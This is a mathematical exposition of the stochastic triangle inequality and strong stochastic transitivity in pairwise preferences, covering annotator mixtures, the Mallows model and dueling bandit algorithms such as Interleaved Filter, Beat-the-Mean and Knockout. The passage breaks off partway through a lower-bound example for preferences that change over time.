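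Pooling is harmless if everyone has the same ranking. Suppose that each person m ranks i above j above k, and that each person's own gaps satisfy SST and the STI. People may still differ in how strong their preferences are and how often they make mistakes. If person m makes a share w_m of the comparisons for every pair, each pooled gap is a weighted average of individual gaps, and

Δ(i,k) = Σ w_m Δ_m(i,k) ≤ Σ w_m (Δ_m(i,j) + Δ_m(j,k)) = Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k).

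SST also holds for the mixture, for the same reason. Every annotator m has Δ_m(i,k) ≥ Δ_m(i,j) and Δ_m(i,k) ≥ Δ_m(j,k), and averaging preserves both inequalities. So a mixture of careful and careless annotators can't violate either condition if they agree on the order.

The argument doesn't apply to the 45/45/10 population because its groups satisfy different inequalities. For someone who ranks the answers i, k, j, the STI limits Δ(i,j) rather than Δ(i,k).

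### The small-bonus example

Choice theorists have long discussed cases in which everyone agrees about one pair but not about the others. He and Natenzon trace the standard example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. In 1965 Luce and Suppes attributed it to L. J. Savage. In Savage's version, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't decide the choice, yet the child immediately picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. In 1972 Tversky retold the story with a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome.

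The example is usually an argument against SST. If people split evenly between Paris and Rome, and everyone prefers Paris with the bonus to plain Paris, SST requires everyone to prefer Paris with the bonus to Rome, but a small bonus shouldn't change the mind of everyone who preferred Rome.

Preferences among the same trips can instead violate the STI, depending on where Rome falls in the ranking. Suppose 10% of people prefer Rome to plain Paris but prefer Paris with the bonus to Rome. Everyone else either prefers both Paris trips to Rome or prefers Rome to both.

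| Share who prefer plain Paris to Rome | Majority ranking | Gap, top to middle | Gap, middle to bottom | End-to-end gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Paris with bonus, Paris, Rome | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | breaks SST |
| 45% | Paris with bonus, Rome, Paris | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | breaks the STI |
| 30% | Rome, Paris with bonus, Paris | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | breaks SST |

The middle row repeats the annotator example, with Rome as j. Rome ranks between the two Paris trips only if the bonus changes whether a majority prefers Paris to Rome, which here means that plain Paris has between 40% and 50% support against Rome. The two intermediate gaps then add up to the share of people whose choice the bonus changes. A smaller bonus therefore makes the STI failure more severe, but the failure occurs only if Paris and Rome are more evenly matched. If they aren't matched that closely, the trips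 violate SST, unless opinion about Rome is unanimous in one of the two comparisons.

Written answers can follow the same pattern, for example when people compare an answer, a copy of it with a typo, and a different answer. Nearly everyone prefers the original to the copy with the typo, but people split almost evenly when comparing the different answer with either version. The STI fails if the different answer ranks between the two versions, and SST fails if it ranks above or below both.

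The snack choices discussed in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) resemble the top row of the table. In one experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The gaps of 0.34, 0.08 and 0.11 break SST. Si shows that fixed rankings can produce the same numbers, so the violation need not mean that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. The numbers match if 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 3% rank them KitKat, fruit, M&M's; 23% rank them fruit, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% rank them fruit, M&M's, KitKat.

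### Noise that differs between options

If the noise in the Thurstone model is independent, the probability that i beats j is

p(i,j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where u_i is the mean perceived value of option i and σ_i is the standard deviation of its noise. The STI holds when the noise is equal, but with unequal noise the same difference in means can give very different probabilities.

Suppose three films have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 3 and 0.1. Viewers largely agree about the first and third films, but some love the second and others hate it. Any comparison with the second film is close to even, so both intermediate gaps are about 0.07. The first film almost always beats the third, so the end-to-end gap is almost 0.5, nearly four times the sum of the intermediate gaps, which is the most the inequality allows.

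This happens only when the divisive film ranks in the middle. If the standard deviations are instead 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the gaps are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.13, which violate SST.

Equal noise can also break the STI if it is correlated, as when a viewer's mood might affect two similar films in the same way. Suppose the three films' utilities have means of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise on the first and third has a correlation of 0.99. When a viewer compares those two, the shared noise cancels, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.14. The intermediate gaps are 0.03 each, while the end-to-end gap is 0.42.

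### Dividing by a distance

He and Natenzon study a more general formula, the moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

p(i,j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i,j)).

Here d(i,j) is a distance that measures how different two options are, so it obeys the geometric triangle inequality, d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k). For a given difference in utility, a greater distance brings the probability closer to one half. The Thurstone model is a special case in which d(i,j) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived values.

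They prove that a set of choice probabilities fits this model if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity, in their slightly stricter version. Halff had already found the main step in one direction. If u_i ≥ u_j ≥ u_k, the geometric inequality gives

(u_i − u_k)/d(i,k) ≥ ((u_i − u_j) + (u_j − u_k)) / (d(i,j) + d(j,k)).

The right side lies between the two intermediate ratios, (u_i − u_j)/d(i,j) and (u_j − u_k)/d(j,k), so the left side is at least as large as the smaller ratio. Because F is increasing, the end-to-end gap is at least as large as the smaller intermediate gap. For the converse, He and Natenzon use each option's position in the ranking as its utility, then construct distances that reproduce the order of the probabilities. If the distances don't have to obey the triangle inequality, the model fits any probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity.

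The triangle inequality for distances doesn't imply the STI, despite the shared name. It keeps d(i,k) from being so large that the end-to-end gap is too small, but it doesn't prevent the small values of d(i,k) that make the STI fail. The model rules out many orderings of the gaps. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings that weak transitivity allows. But everything the model rules out involves an end-to-end gap that is too small.

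A ceiling follows if one also knows how the distances compare. Let M be the larger of d(i,j) and d(j,k) divided by d(i,k), or 1 if that ratio is below 1. Let G(x) = F(x) − 1/2 be concave for x ≥ 0, as it is for the logistic and normal links. If x and y are the two intermediate ratios, the end-to-end ratio is

(x·d(i,j) + y·d(j,k)) / d(i,k) ≤ M(x + y).

Concavity gives G(M(x + y)) ≤ M·G(x + y) ≤ M(G(x) + G(y)), so the triple satisfies the relaxed STI with λ = M. The ordinary STI holds if the best and worst options are at least as far from each other as either is from the middle one. In the Thurstone model with independent noise, the STI therefore holds whenever the middle option has the least noise or ties for the least.

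M can be large in elimination by aspects, another special case in He and Natenzon's list. In this model, people ignore the features that two options share, and p(i,j) is the weight of i's unshared features divided by the total weight of both options' unshared features. Suppose Paris and Rome share no features, and the weights are 10 for Paris's features, 10.5 for Rome's and 1 for the bonus. Paris with the bonus beats Rome with probability 11/21.5, Rome beats plain Paris with probability 10.5/20.5, and Paris with the bonus always beats plain Paris. The gaps are 0.012, 0.012 and 0.50, so the end-to-end gap is about 21 times the ceiling. The distances are 21.5, 20.5 and 1, so M = 21.5 and the bound is nearly exact.

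Nested logit, which economists use to model demand, can also break the STI, but less severely. It sorts options into groups and places options in the same group closer together than options in different groups. Suppose the best and worst of three options are in the same group, at a distance of 0.2, and the middle option is at a distance of 1 from both. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 then give a gap of 0.12 between best and middle, 0.12 between middle and worst, and 0.49 between best and worst, which is about twice the 0.24 that the STI allows.

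Three pooled probabilities can't show whether an STI failure comes from disagreement between people or from the similarity of two options, because both explanations fit any failure. If disagreement is the cause, someone collecting comparisons can restore the STI by sorting people into groups with the same ranking, provided each person satisfies it. Sorting won't help if similarity is the cause, because each person's own choices can then break the STI.

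SST failures are sometimes more informative. Si gives the example of p(i,j) = p(j,k) = 0.9 and p(i,k) = 0.6. One person who finds i and k hard to compare can produce these numbers, but no mixture of people who each follow simple scalability can. The moderate utility model can't either, since 0.6 is less than 0.9.

Pooling can break moderate transitivity even among people who share a ranking. If one person has gaps of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.02 and another has gaps of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.02, both satisfy moderate transitivity, but their average gaps of 0.205, 0.205 and 0.02 don't. The STI holds for both people, so by the earlier proof it also holds for the average.

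### Mallows rankings

The Mallows model describes a population whose rankings cluster around a central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^D, where D is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. Most people's rankings are close to the central one when φ is small, and all rankings are equally likely when φ is 1.

Direct calculation shows that this model satisfies the STI, but two papers state without proof that it doesn't. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) therefore concludes that its guarantees for finding a near-best option don't cover the model. The other paper is the dueling bandit survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which makes the claim in a footnote.

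With three options, the central ranking 1, 2, 3 has weight 1. Its two rotations each reverse two pairs and have weight φ². The two rankings that swap one pair of neighbours have weight φ each, and the full reversal has weight φ³. By the count for error-free annotators, the amount by which the STI holds is half the difference between the share who hold the central ranking or a rotation and the share who hold any other ranking. The two intermediate gaps are equal, so

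2Δ(1,2) − Δ(1,3) = (1 − 2φ + 2φ² − φ³) / (2(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³)) = (1 − φ)(1 − φ + φ²) / (2(1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)).

This is positive for every φ below 1 and zero at φ = 1, where all the gaps vanish. With φ = 0.5, for example, the intermediate gaps are each 0.167 and the end-to-end gap is 0.262, below the ceiling of 0.333.

For longer rankings, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, give a formula due to Mallows. If i is d places above j in the central ranking and φ is below 1, then

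p(d) = h(d + 1) − h(d), where h(x) = x/(1 − φ^x).

They show that h is convex, so p(d) rises with d, which gives SST. As with link functions, the STI follows if the gap is concave in d and not negative at d = 0. To check this, let L = ln(1/φ) and rewrite h(x) as x/2 + k(x), where k(x) = (x/2)·coth(Lx/2) and coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The x/2 terms contribute exactly 1/2 to p(d), so

Δ(d) = k(d + 1) − k(d).

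Since k increases from its limiting value of 1/L at x = 0, Δ(0) is positive. This value only helps with the proof, as an option compared with itself still has a gap of zero. The second derivative of Δ(d) is k″(d + 1) − k″(d), so the gap is concave if k″ falls as x grows. With t = Lx, differentiating k three times shows that the slope of k″ has the same sign as

3 sinh t − t(2 + cosh t).

Both terms start with 3t when expanded in powers of t. For each n ≥ 1, the coefficient of t^(2n+1) is 3/(2n + 1)! in the first term and 1/(2n)! in the second. The first coefficient is never larger than the second, because 2n + 1 is at least 3, so the expression is never positive for t > 0. This means that k″ never rises and Δ(d) is concave. The standard Mallows model satisfies both SST and the STI, for any number of options and every φ.

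This also explains a simulation result that Falahatgar and colleagues found surprising. They ran their algorithm, a knockout tournament with repeated comparisons, on Mallows rankings of ten options, with nine values of φ from 0.03 to 0.99. It returned the Condorcet winner in every run except 10 of the 100 at φ = 0.99, when it returned the second-best option. The gap between that option and the best is only 0.0025, well within the tolerance of 0.05. The Mallows model satisfies both conditions their theorem assumes, so the guarantee covers these cases after all.

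The STI also holds for a mixture of Mallows populations with the same central ranking but different values of φ, because averaging preserves the inequality. It can fail if the central rankings differ. For example, in a mixture with 45% of theweight centred on i, k, j, 45% on j, i, k and 10% on i, j, k, the gaps approach 0.05 for i over j, 0.05 for j over k and 0.50 for i over k as φ falls towards zero.

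## What the inequality gives a learner when preferences are fixed

In the dueling bandit problem, a learner looks for the best of n options by choosing T pairs to compare, one after another. It may compare an option with itself. The preference probabilities stay the same throughout.

The learner usually can't make enough comparisons to study every pair. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and a pair with a gap of 0.05 takes hundreds of comparisons to settle. The STI helps because it bounds some of the gaps the learner hasn't measured.

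Some learners have to limit their use of poor options while they learn, as when a search engine tries out ranking methods on real users. Regret measures how far the options they compare fall short of the best one. Let option 1 be the best. When the learner compares i with j, Yue and colleagues add Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j) to the "strong" regret and only the smaller of the two gaps to the "weak" regret. If the best option beats i 60% of the time and j 90% of the time, the comparison adds 0.50 to strong regret and 0.10 to weak regret. Strong regret suits the search engine because users see results from both methods. A learner that has found the best option can stop adding to either total by comparing that option with itself.

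Other learners only have to return a good option at the end, and every comparison they make counts equally. Their usual target is an ε-maximum, an option that loses to the best one with probability at most 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.05, an option that loses to the best one 54% of the time is good enough. The learner must return an ε-maximum with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen in advance.

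### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues introduced the STI and the Interleaved Filter algorithm in the same paper. The algorithm repeatedly compares one option, the candidate, with each remaining option in turn. It drops any option that the candidate clearly beats. If an option clearly beats the candidate, that option becomes the new candidate and a new round begins.

A match is all the comparisons between two options in one round. A match between options with a gap of g lasts at most about L/g² comparisons, where L is proportional to log T. If the candidate is j and the best option is still in play, the best option beats j after about L/Δ(1,j)² comparisons, which ends the round. The matches in a round run side by side, so none can last longer than that.

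The candidate's own contribution to the regret of a match is therefore at most Δ(1,j) · L/Δ(1,j)² = L/Δ(1,j). This is enough to bound the weak regret, with no need for the STI. But strong regret also includes the opponent's gap, Δ(1,i), which could be much larger than Δ(1,j). The proof deals with it in three cases:

- **i ranks above j.** SST gives Δ(1,i) ≤ Δ(1,j), so each comparison costs at most 2Δ(1,j).
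- **i ranks below j, and Δ(j,i) ≤ Δ(1,j).** The STI gives Δ(1,i) ≤ Δ(1,j) + Δ(j,i) ≤ 2Δ(1,j), so each comparison costs at most 3Δ(1,j).
- **i ranks below j, and Δ(j,i) > Δ(1,j).** By the STI, each comparison costs at most 2Δ(1,j) + Δ(j,i), which is less than 3Δ(j,i). This may be a lot, but j beats i after only about L/Δ(j,i)² comparisons. The match costs at most 3L/Δ(j,i), which is less than 3L/Δ(1,j).

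So every match adds regret of at most 3L/Δ(1,j), and under SST this bound is at most 3L/Δ(1,2). Yue and colleagues note that the relaxed STI is also sufficient. The same three cases then give a factor of 1 + 2λ instead of 3.

Without any form of the STI, the argument fails when candidate j is nearly tied with both the best option and opponent i, but the best option beats i by a wide margin. If Δ(1,j) = Δ(j,i) = 0.01 and Δ(1,i) = 0.49, the match between j and i can last 10,000L comparisons with a regret of 0.50 each, or 5,000L in total. The three cases would have limited the total regret to 300L.

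The rest of the analysis counts matches, which requires only SST. In the worst case, the next candidate is equally likely to be any of the options above the current one, so the algorithm reaches the best option after about log n rounds, or about n log n matches. A second version of the algorithm also drops every option that is behind when the candidate loses, even if the evidence against it is still weak. This reduces the expected number of matches to order n and the expected strong regret to order (n/Δ(1,2)) log T.

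The matches must run side by side. Yue and colleagues point out that an ordinary tournament might compare poor options that are nearly equal. Separating them would take a huge number of comparisons, each adding close to the maximum regret. In Interleaved Filter, a poor candidate soon loses to the best option, and all its matches stop.

Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the order (n/Δ(1,2)) log T on every problem. Their proof uses preferences in which each option beats every option below it by the same gap. These preferences satisfy both SST and the STI, so the limit applies even to an algorithm designed for preferences that meet both conditions.

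### Beat-the-Mean

The regret of Interleaved Filter varies a lot from run to run because it depends on the first candidate. Yue and Joachims's algorithm Beat-the-Mean avoids this by scoring each option against all the others. An option's score is its average probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the options still in play, with its probability of beating itself set to 1/2. The algorithm always picks the option with the fewest comparisons so far for the next one. Once the highest and lowest estimated scores are far enough apart, it drops the lowest-scoring option and deletes all comparisons that involved it.

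This works only if the best option's score is well above the worst one's, and the STI guarantees that it is. Let W be the set of options still in play and k the worst of them. The difference between the scores of options 1 and k is the average, over all h in W, of

Δ(1,h) + Δ(h,k).

By the STI, this sum is at least Δ(1,k) for every h ranked between 1 and k, and it equals Δ(1,k) when h is 1 or k. The best option therefore outscores the worst by at least Δ(1,k), however many options there are.

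A ranking alone guarantees a much smaller difference in scores, because the sums for the options in between could be close to zero and only the two terms for 1 and k would be certain to contribute. With 100 options, the difference might be only a fiftieth of the gap, and detecting it would take about 2,500 times as many comparisons. The relaxed STI guarantees a much larger difference, of at least Δ(1,k)/λ.

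Yue and Joachims keep the STI but relax SST, which they consider far easier to violate in practice, partly because of data from a search engine. Their regret bound is of order γ⁷(n/Δ) log T, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. It holds with high probability, whereas the bound for Interleaved Filter holds only on average.

They also compared the two algorithms in simulations with up to 500 options and ten billion comparisons. When SST held, both algorithms' average regret grew in proportion to the number of options, but Interleaved Filter's regret varied much more. They then violated SST by having each option beat every lower-ranked option by 0.10, except that the gap between adjacent options below the top one was 0.10γ. At γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of options, while Beat-the-Mean's still grew in proportion. In simulations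 with 500 options and γ between 1.1 and 1.5, Interleaved Filter's behaviour changed near γ = 1.3.

This happens because a candidate loses fastest to the option just above it, since a gap of 0.13 takes only about 59% as many comparisons to detect as a gap of 0.10. The option just above therefore tends to replace the candidate, and the algorithm moves up the ranking one place at a time. It can need about n rounds instead of log n, and its regret can grow as n².

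These simulations don't test what happens when the STI fails, because the preferences satisfy it for every γ in the experiment. In any triple, the top and bottom options aren't neighbours, so their gap is 0.10, while the other two gaps add up to at least 0.20.

### Knockout tournaments

Falahatgar and colleagues use a knockout tournament to find an ε-maximum. Their algorithm, Knockout, pairs the options at random, compares each pair many times, and sends the winners to the next round. Each round halves the number of options, so 1,024 options take ten rounds.

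The best option may lose to one that is almost as good, which may then lose to another that is almost as good, and so on. Knockout limits the drop in quality in each round by setting a tolerance. It compares each pair enough times that, if their gap is at least the tolerance, the better option wins with high probability. So if the best remaining option loses, the option that beat it is very likely within the tolerance. By SST, the best option in the next round is within the tolerance too.

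The STI makes it possible to add up these losses. Let b₁ be the best option at the start, b₂ the best after one round, and so on. After m rounds,

Δ(b₁,b_{m+1}) ≤ Δ(b₁,b₂) + Δ(b₂,b₃) + … + Δ(b_m,b_{m+1}).

Falahatgar and colleagues set the tolerance in round i to cε/2^(i/3), where c = 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 0.26. For ε = 0.05, the first three tolerances are about 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006. The tolerances add up to at most ε over any number of rounds, so the winner is an ε-maximum.

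Later rounds have stricter tolerances but fewer pairs. The number of pairs halves each round, while the number of comparisons per pair rises by a factor of about 1.6. Each round therefore uses roughly 20% fewer comparisons than the one before, and the total is of order (n/ε²) log(1/δ). No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Beat-the-Mean can also find an ε-maximum, but its guaranteed bound on comparisons is larger by a factor of about log n.

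If the STI fails, small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a learner runs a knockout tournament with four options. Options 1 and 2 are nearly tied, as are options 2 and 3, but option 1 always beats option 3. Option 2 might knock out option 1, then lose the final to option 3. Two near-ties would then have led the learner to pick an option that always loses to option 1.

Knockout is also more sensitive to the relaxed STI than the other two algorithms, because it applies the inequality many times. If we repeatedly split the chain of losses from ten rounds in half, λ multiplies each loss at most four times. With λ = 1.5, the total loss could be about five times as large. Reducing the tolerances by the same factor to compensate would take roughly 26 times as many comparisons.

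With the ordinary STI, the proofs for all three algorithms use the inequality only for triples that contain the best option, so the algorithms' guarantees hold even if it fails for triples of other options.

### What each assumption costs

Later in 2017, Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues showed in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* that SST alone is enough to find an ε-maximum with order n comparisons. They wanted to avoid assuming the STI, which they call "somewhat less-natural" than SST.

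Their basic method keeps a running champion and tests each of the other options against it in turn. A challenger takes over only if the test indicates that it is better by about ε. As long as the tests are accurate, a worse option never replaces the champion. The best option can fail to take over only if the champion is already within ε of it, and by SST every later champion is also within ε. This keeps losses from adding up as they can in a knockout tournament, where a slightly worse option can win a near-tie in every round.

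This method needs on the order of n log n comparisons when δ is fixed. To remove the log n factor, the algorithm first finds a fairly good option from a random sample. It then drops most of the options that aren't clearly better than that one and runs the basic method on the few that are left.

In *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, Falahatgar and colleagues extended the results to weaker forms of transitivity and found the optimal number of comparisons for ranking under SST and the STI. The thesis *Maxing, Ranking and Preference Learning* brings these results together. The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with n when ε and δ are fixed. In an ε-ranking, no option loses with probability above 1/2 + ε to an option ranked below it.

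| Assumption | To find an ε-maximum | To find an ε-ranking, or estimate every probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | n² | n², up to a factor of log n |
| Moderate transitivity | n | n², up to a factor of log n |
| SST | n | n², up to a factor of log n |
| SST and the STI | n | n log n |

Once SST holds, the STI doesn't change how many comparisons a learner needs to find a good option, but it greatly reduces the number needed to rank all the options. For 1,000 options, n² is a million and n log n is about 7,000.

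Under weak transitivity, finding a good option takes many comparisons because an option's results against most rivals may not reveal which rival beats it. In these results, an ε-maximum must not lose clearly to any option, which under SST is the same as not losing clearly to the best one. Suppose each option clearly beats the one just below it and almost ties with everything further down. Only the top option never loses clearly. Checking whether an option loses clearly to any other can mean comparing it with nearly all of them, and most options need this check.

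Adding the STI to weak transitivity wouldn't help here, because these preferences already satisfy the STI: the end-to-end gap in every triple is close to zero. Moderate transitivity does rule out this kind of problem, because these preferences violate it.

### One decisive pair among near-ties

Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues use an example to prove that ranking under SST alone takes order n² comparisons. Option 1 always beats option n. Every other pair has a gap below 1/n¹⁰, so comparing it is almost the same as tossing a fair coin. These preferences satisfy SST but violate the STI, as do the gaps of ε, ε and 1/2 in Suk and Agarwal's proof.

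A ranking is accurate enough here if it places option 1 above option n. But the learner doesn't know which two options these are, and no other comparison gives it a useful clue. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, so a learner that makes 50,000 comparisons has at most about a 10% chance of trying the decisive pair. Otherwise it has to guess the order, so it succeeds about 55% of the time. To succeed seven times in eight, it would have to try about three quarters of all pairs.

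Finding a good option in the same example is easy, because every option except option n almost ties with the best.

SST and the STI together rule out hidden pairs like this, because they force two options that nearly tie with each other to do almost equally well against every other option. Suppose i ranks above j with Δ(i,j) = g, and compare both with a third option h. If h ranks below both, SST gives Δ(i,h) ≥ Δ(j,h) and the STI gives Δ(i,h) ≤ Δ(j,h) + g, so the two gaps differ by at most g. The same reasoning works if h ranks above both. If h ranks between them, SST gives Δ(i,h) ≤ g and Δ(h,j) ≤ g, so Δ(i,h) and Δ(j,h) differ by at most 2g.

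The 2017 ranking algorithm of Falahatgar and colleagues uses this. It ranks a random sample of options, called anchors, and then finds where each remaining option belongs with a binary search that tolerates noisy answers. An option that nearly ties with an anchor can go next to it without further comparisons. Only a few options between any two anchors still need sorting, and the algorithm sorts them with a version of merge sort. Each merge can add a small error to the order, but the STI limits the total error, as it does in Knockout. The algorithm uses on the order of n log n (log log n)³ comparisons, and the 2018 algorithm removes the (log log n)³ factor.

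A ranking also lets the learner estimate every probability with fewer comparisons. Under SST, an option's gap over its opponents never shrinks as the opponents get worse, so the learner can search the ranking for the few places where the gap crosses a multiple of ε instead of comparing the option with all n − 1 others.

SST alone allows good estimates on average. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) measures the squared error averaged over all pairs, and proves that the best achievable error falls roughly as 1/n under SST but stays above a fixed constant under moderate or weak transitivity. This is consistent with the hard case for ranking, because missing one pair out of 499,500 hardly changes an average. The STI matters when a learner has to get every pair approximately right.

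### Methods that need only a Condorcet winner

A learner may not need SST or the STI to keep regret low. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) assume only that a Condorcet winner exists.

Their algorithm, RUCB, estimates each preference probability optimistically, by adding to the observed win rate a bonus that shrinks as the pair accumulates comparisons. An option can be champion if these estimates give it at least an even chance against every other option. RUCB picks one of these options as champion, then picks the opponent with the highest estimated chance of beating it. As the estimates improve, RUCB more often compares the Condorcet winner with itself, which adds no regret.

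The regret of RUCB is of order n log T for large T. SAVAGE, an earlier method that also needed only a Condorcet winner, had a guarantee of order n² log T. Zoghi and colleagues call their result surprising, because without further assumptions the preferences involve about n²/2 separate probabilities. When the Condorcet winner beats every other option by the same gap, the result matches a lower bound that Yue and colleagues proved with examples satisfying both SST and the STI. So the best achievable worst-case regret grows at the same rate in n and T with or without the STI.

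The STI becomes unnecessary in the long run because the learner can include the best option in nearly every comparison. Each comparison of the best option with option i adds only Δ(1,i) to the strong regret, and about L/Δ(1,i)² comparisons are enough to rule i out. Ruling out i therefore adds about L/Δ(1,i) in total, the same order as in the analysis of Interleaved Filter, and the calculation involves no third option. The STI is useful while the learner is still comparing options that are both worse than the best.

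That early period can be long. The guarantee for RUCB includes a start-up term that doesn't depend on T but grows roughly as n². The part that grows with log T can also be large when the gaps are unequal. For option i, it is proportional to (Δ(1,i) + 4D)/Δ(1,i)², where D is the largest gap between the Condorcet winner and any other option. If Δ(1,i) is 0.01 and D is 0.5, this is about 200 times the 1/Δ(1,i) in the long-run calculation. But these are upper bounds, and RUCB had much lower regret than Beat-the-Mean and SAVAGE in experiments with data from a search application.

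### Replicable dueling bandits

Recent work still assumes the STI when it helps to control average scores. For example, Deb and colleagues published work in October 2026 on learners that repeat their comparisons when rerun, so that others can check the conclusions. Two runs share the learner's internal random numbers but receive independent answers from users. The learner is ρ-replicable if both runs choose the same pair at every step with probability at least 1 − ρ.

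Ordinary learners fail this test because one different answer can change every later choice. Deb and colleagues have the learner act only on rounded scores. If two runs estimate a score as 0.612 and 0.618, rounding both to the same randomly placed and coarse enough grid will usually give the same number, and both runs will then drop the same options.

They build on Beat-the-Mean and use the STI for the same purpose, to guarantee that the best option outscores the worst by at least their gap. They also give an example in which the best option doesn't have the highest score:

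p(1,2) = 0.55, p(1,3) = 0.80, p(2,3) = 0.95.

Option 1 beats both of the others, but option 2 beats option 3 by more than option 1 does. If each option's comparison with itself counts as 0.5, the average scores are 0.617 for option 1, 0.633 for option 2 and 0.250 for option 3. The preferences satisfy the STI, since option 1's margin over option 3 (0.30) is less than the sum of its margin over option 2 (0.05) and option 2's margin over option 3 (0.45). They satisfy relaxed SST only if γ is at least 1.5. A learner that kept only the top scorer would discard the best option, even if it knew every score exactly.

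Under relaxed SST, the learner therefore drops only one option at a time, the one with the lowest score. Its expected regret is at most of order γ⁸n⁴H/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the sum of 1/Δ(1,i) over all options except the best. Under ordinary SST, the best option always has the highest score, so the learner can drop several options at once and the bound improves to n²H/ρ². For ten options, the second bound is a hundred times smaller, even with γ = 1.

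The difference comes from the number of rounded scores. Each score might differ between the two runs, so the learner has to divide the permitted failure probability ρ among them. Dropping options one at a time takes order n² log T scores, while dropping several at once takes order n log T. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this count, giving the factors n⁴ and n². Deb and colleagues leave open whether a learner could achieve the n² factor under relaxed SST, and whether even that factor is necessary.

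The algorithm for ordinary SST needs SST and the STI only for triples that contain the best option. If i ranks rth among the m remaining options, these conditions guarantee that its score is at least (r/m)Δ(1,i) below the best option's. By the STI, each of the r options ranked at or above i adds at least Δ(1,i) to the total, and by SST the others don't reduce it. For the worst option, r = m, so the guarantee is the same as in Beat-the-Mean.

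In simulations with five options and Bradley–Terry preferences, which satisfy both conditions, the new algorithms met their target of 80% agreement between runs. No two runs of the original Beat-the-Mean agreed throughout.

Deb and colleagues also tested a variant of the SST algorithm on preferences from a language model. Qwen3.8-27B summarised 30 Wikipedia articles for a young child, a humanities student and a domain expert, with a short and a long version for each, giving six options. Another instance of the model compared the summaries in the role of a humanities student who prefers long ones. It judged each pair 30 times per article, with the summaries in reverse order half the time. The long summary for the student was the Condorcet winner, as intended.

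With a target of 75% agreement, 79.5% of paired runs made the same 30,000 comparisons. Without rounding, 29% did, and none did with a learner that updated its choices after every comparison. The experiment supports the use of rounding. It isn't evidence that SST or the STI holds for such judgments, because Deb and colleagues don't report whether the model's preferences satisfied either condition.

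## When preferences change while the learner is learning

Guarantees that assume fixed preferences may not help a search engine whose users' interests shift. Human preferences do seem to change, although it's hard to tell by how much. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of these choices in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed about 6% to 20% of the time. Some of this may be noise around a constant preference, since someone who favours patient A with a fixed probability of 0.9 departs from their usual answer 10% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also fitted models to each person's separate sessions and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is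 stronger evidence of change.

If preferences change, the best option can change too. Let Δ_t(i,j) be the gap between i and j in round t, and let w_t be the Condorcet winner in that round. A learner that compares i_t with j_t has a dynamic regret of

Σ_t [Δ_t(w_t,i_t) + Δ_t(w_t,j_t)] / 2.

This is half the strong regret used for fixed preferences, except that the benchmark w_t can differ from round to round.

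Kleine Buening and Saha use two options to show why the benchmark has to change over time. Option 1 always wins in the first half of T rounds, and option 2 always wins in the second half. A learner that sticks with option 1 has almost no regret against either fixed option, because its losses in the second half cancel its gains in the first. But it chooses the wrong option half the time, so its dynamic regret is T/4.

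No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences can change without limit. For example, if a coin toss before each round decides which of two options is certain to win that round, every choice has an average regret of 1/4. A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on how much the preferences change.

### Significant shifts

Counting every round in which any preference probability changes includes many harmless changes. In another example from Kleine Buening and Saha, option 1 always beats options 2 and 3 by 0.05, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The probabilities change every round, but the learner can keep choosing option 1. Counting only changes of the Condorcet winner avoids this problem, but still includes brief changes between options that nearly tie.

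Significant shifts leave out those changes as well. With K options, an option has significant regret between rounds s₁ and s₂ if its gaps to the winner in each round add up to at least √(K(s₂ − s₁)). This is about as much regret as the hardest fixed preferences would cause over the same number of rounds. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some interval since the last significant shift. Until then, at least one option is safe to keep choosing, even if it is never the best.

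*Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) credits the idea to Suk and Kpotufe's 2022 work on ordinary bandits, which give numerical rewards. Their algorithm has regret of order √(KLT), where L is the number of significant shifts, and doesn't need L as an input. Suk and Agarwal asked whether a learner that sees only comparisons could achieve the same.

### A safe option that no learner can find

The lower bound uses three options and two sets of preferences, A and B. Before each round, a fair coin flip, hidden from the learner, decides which set applies.

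| Comparison | Probability under A | Probability under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 beats option 2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Option 2 beats option 3 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| Option 1 beats option 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

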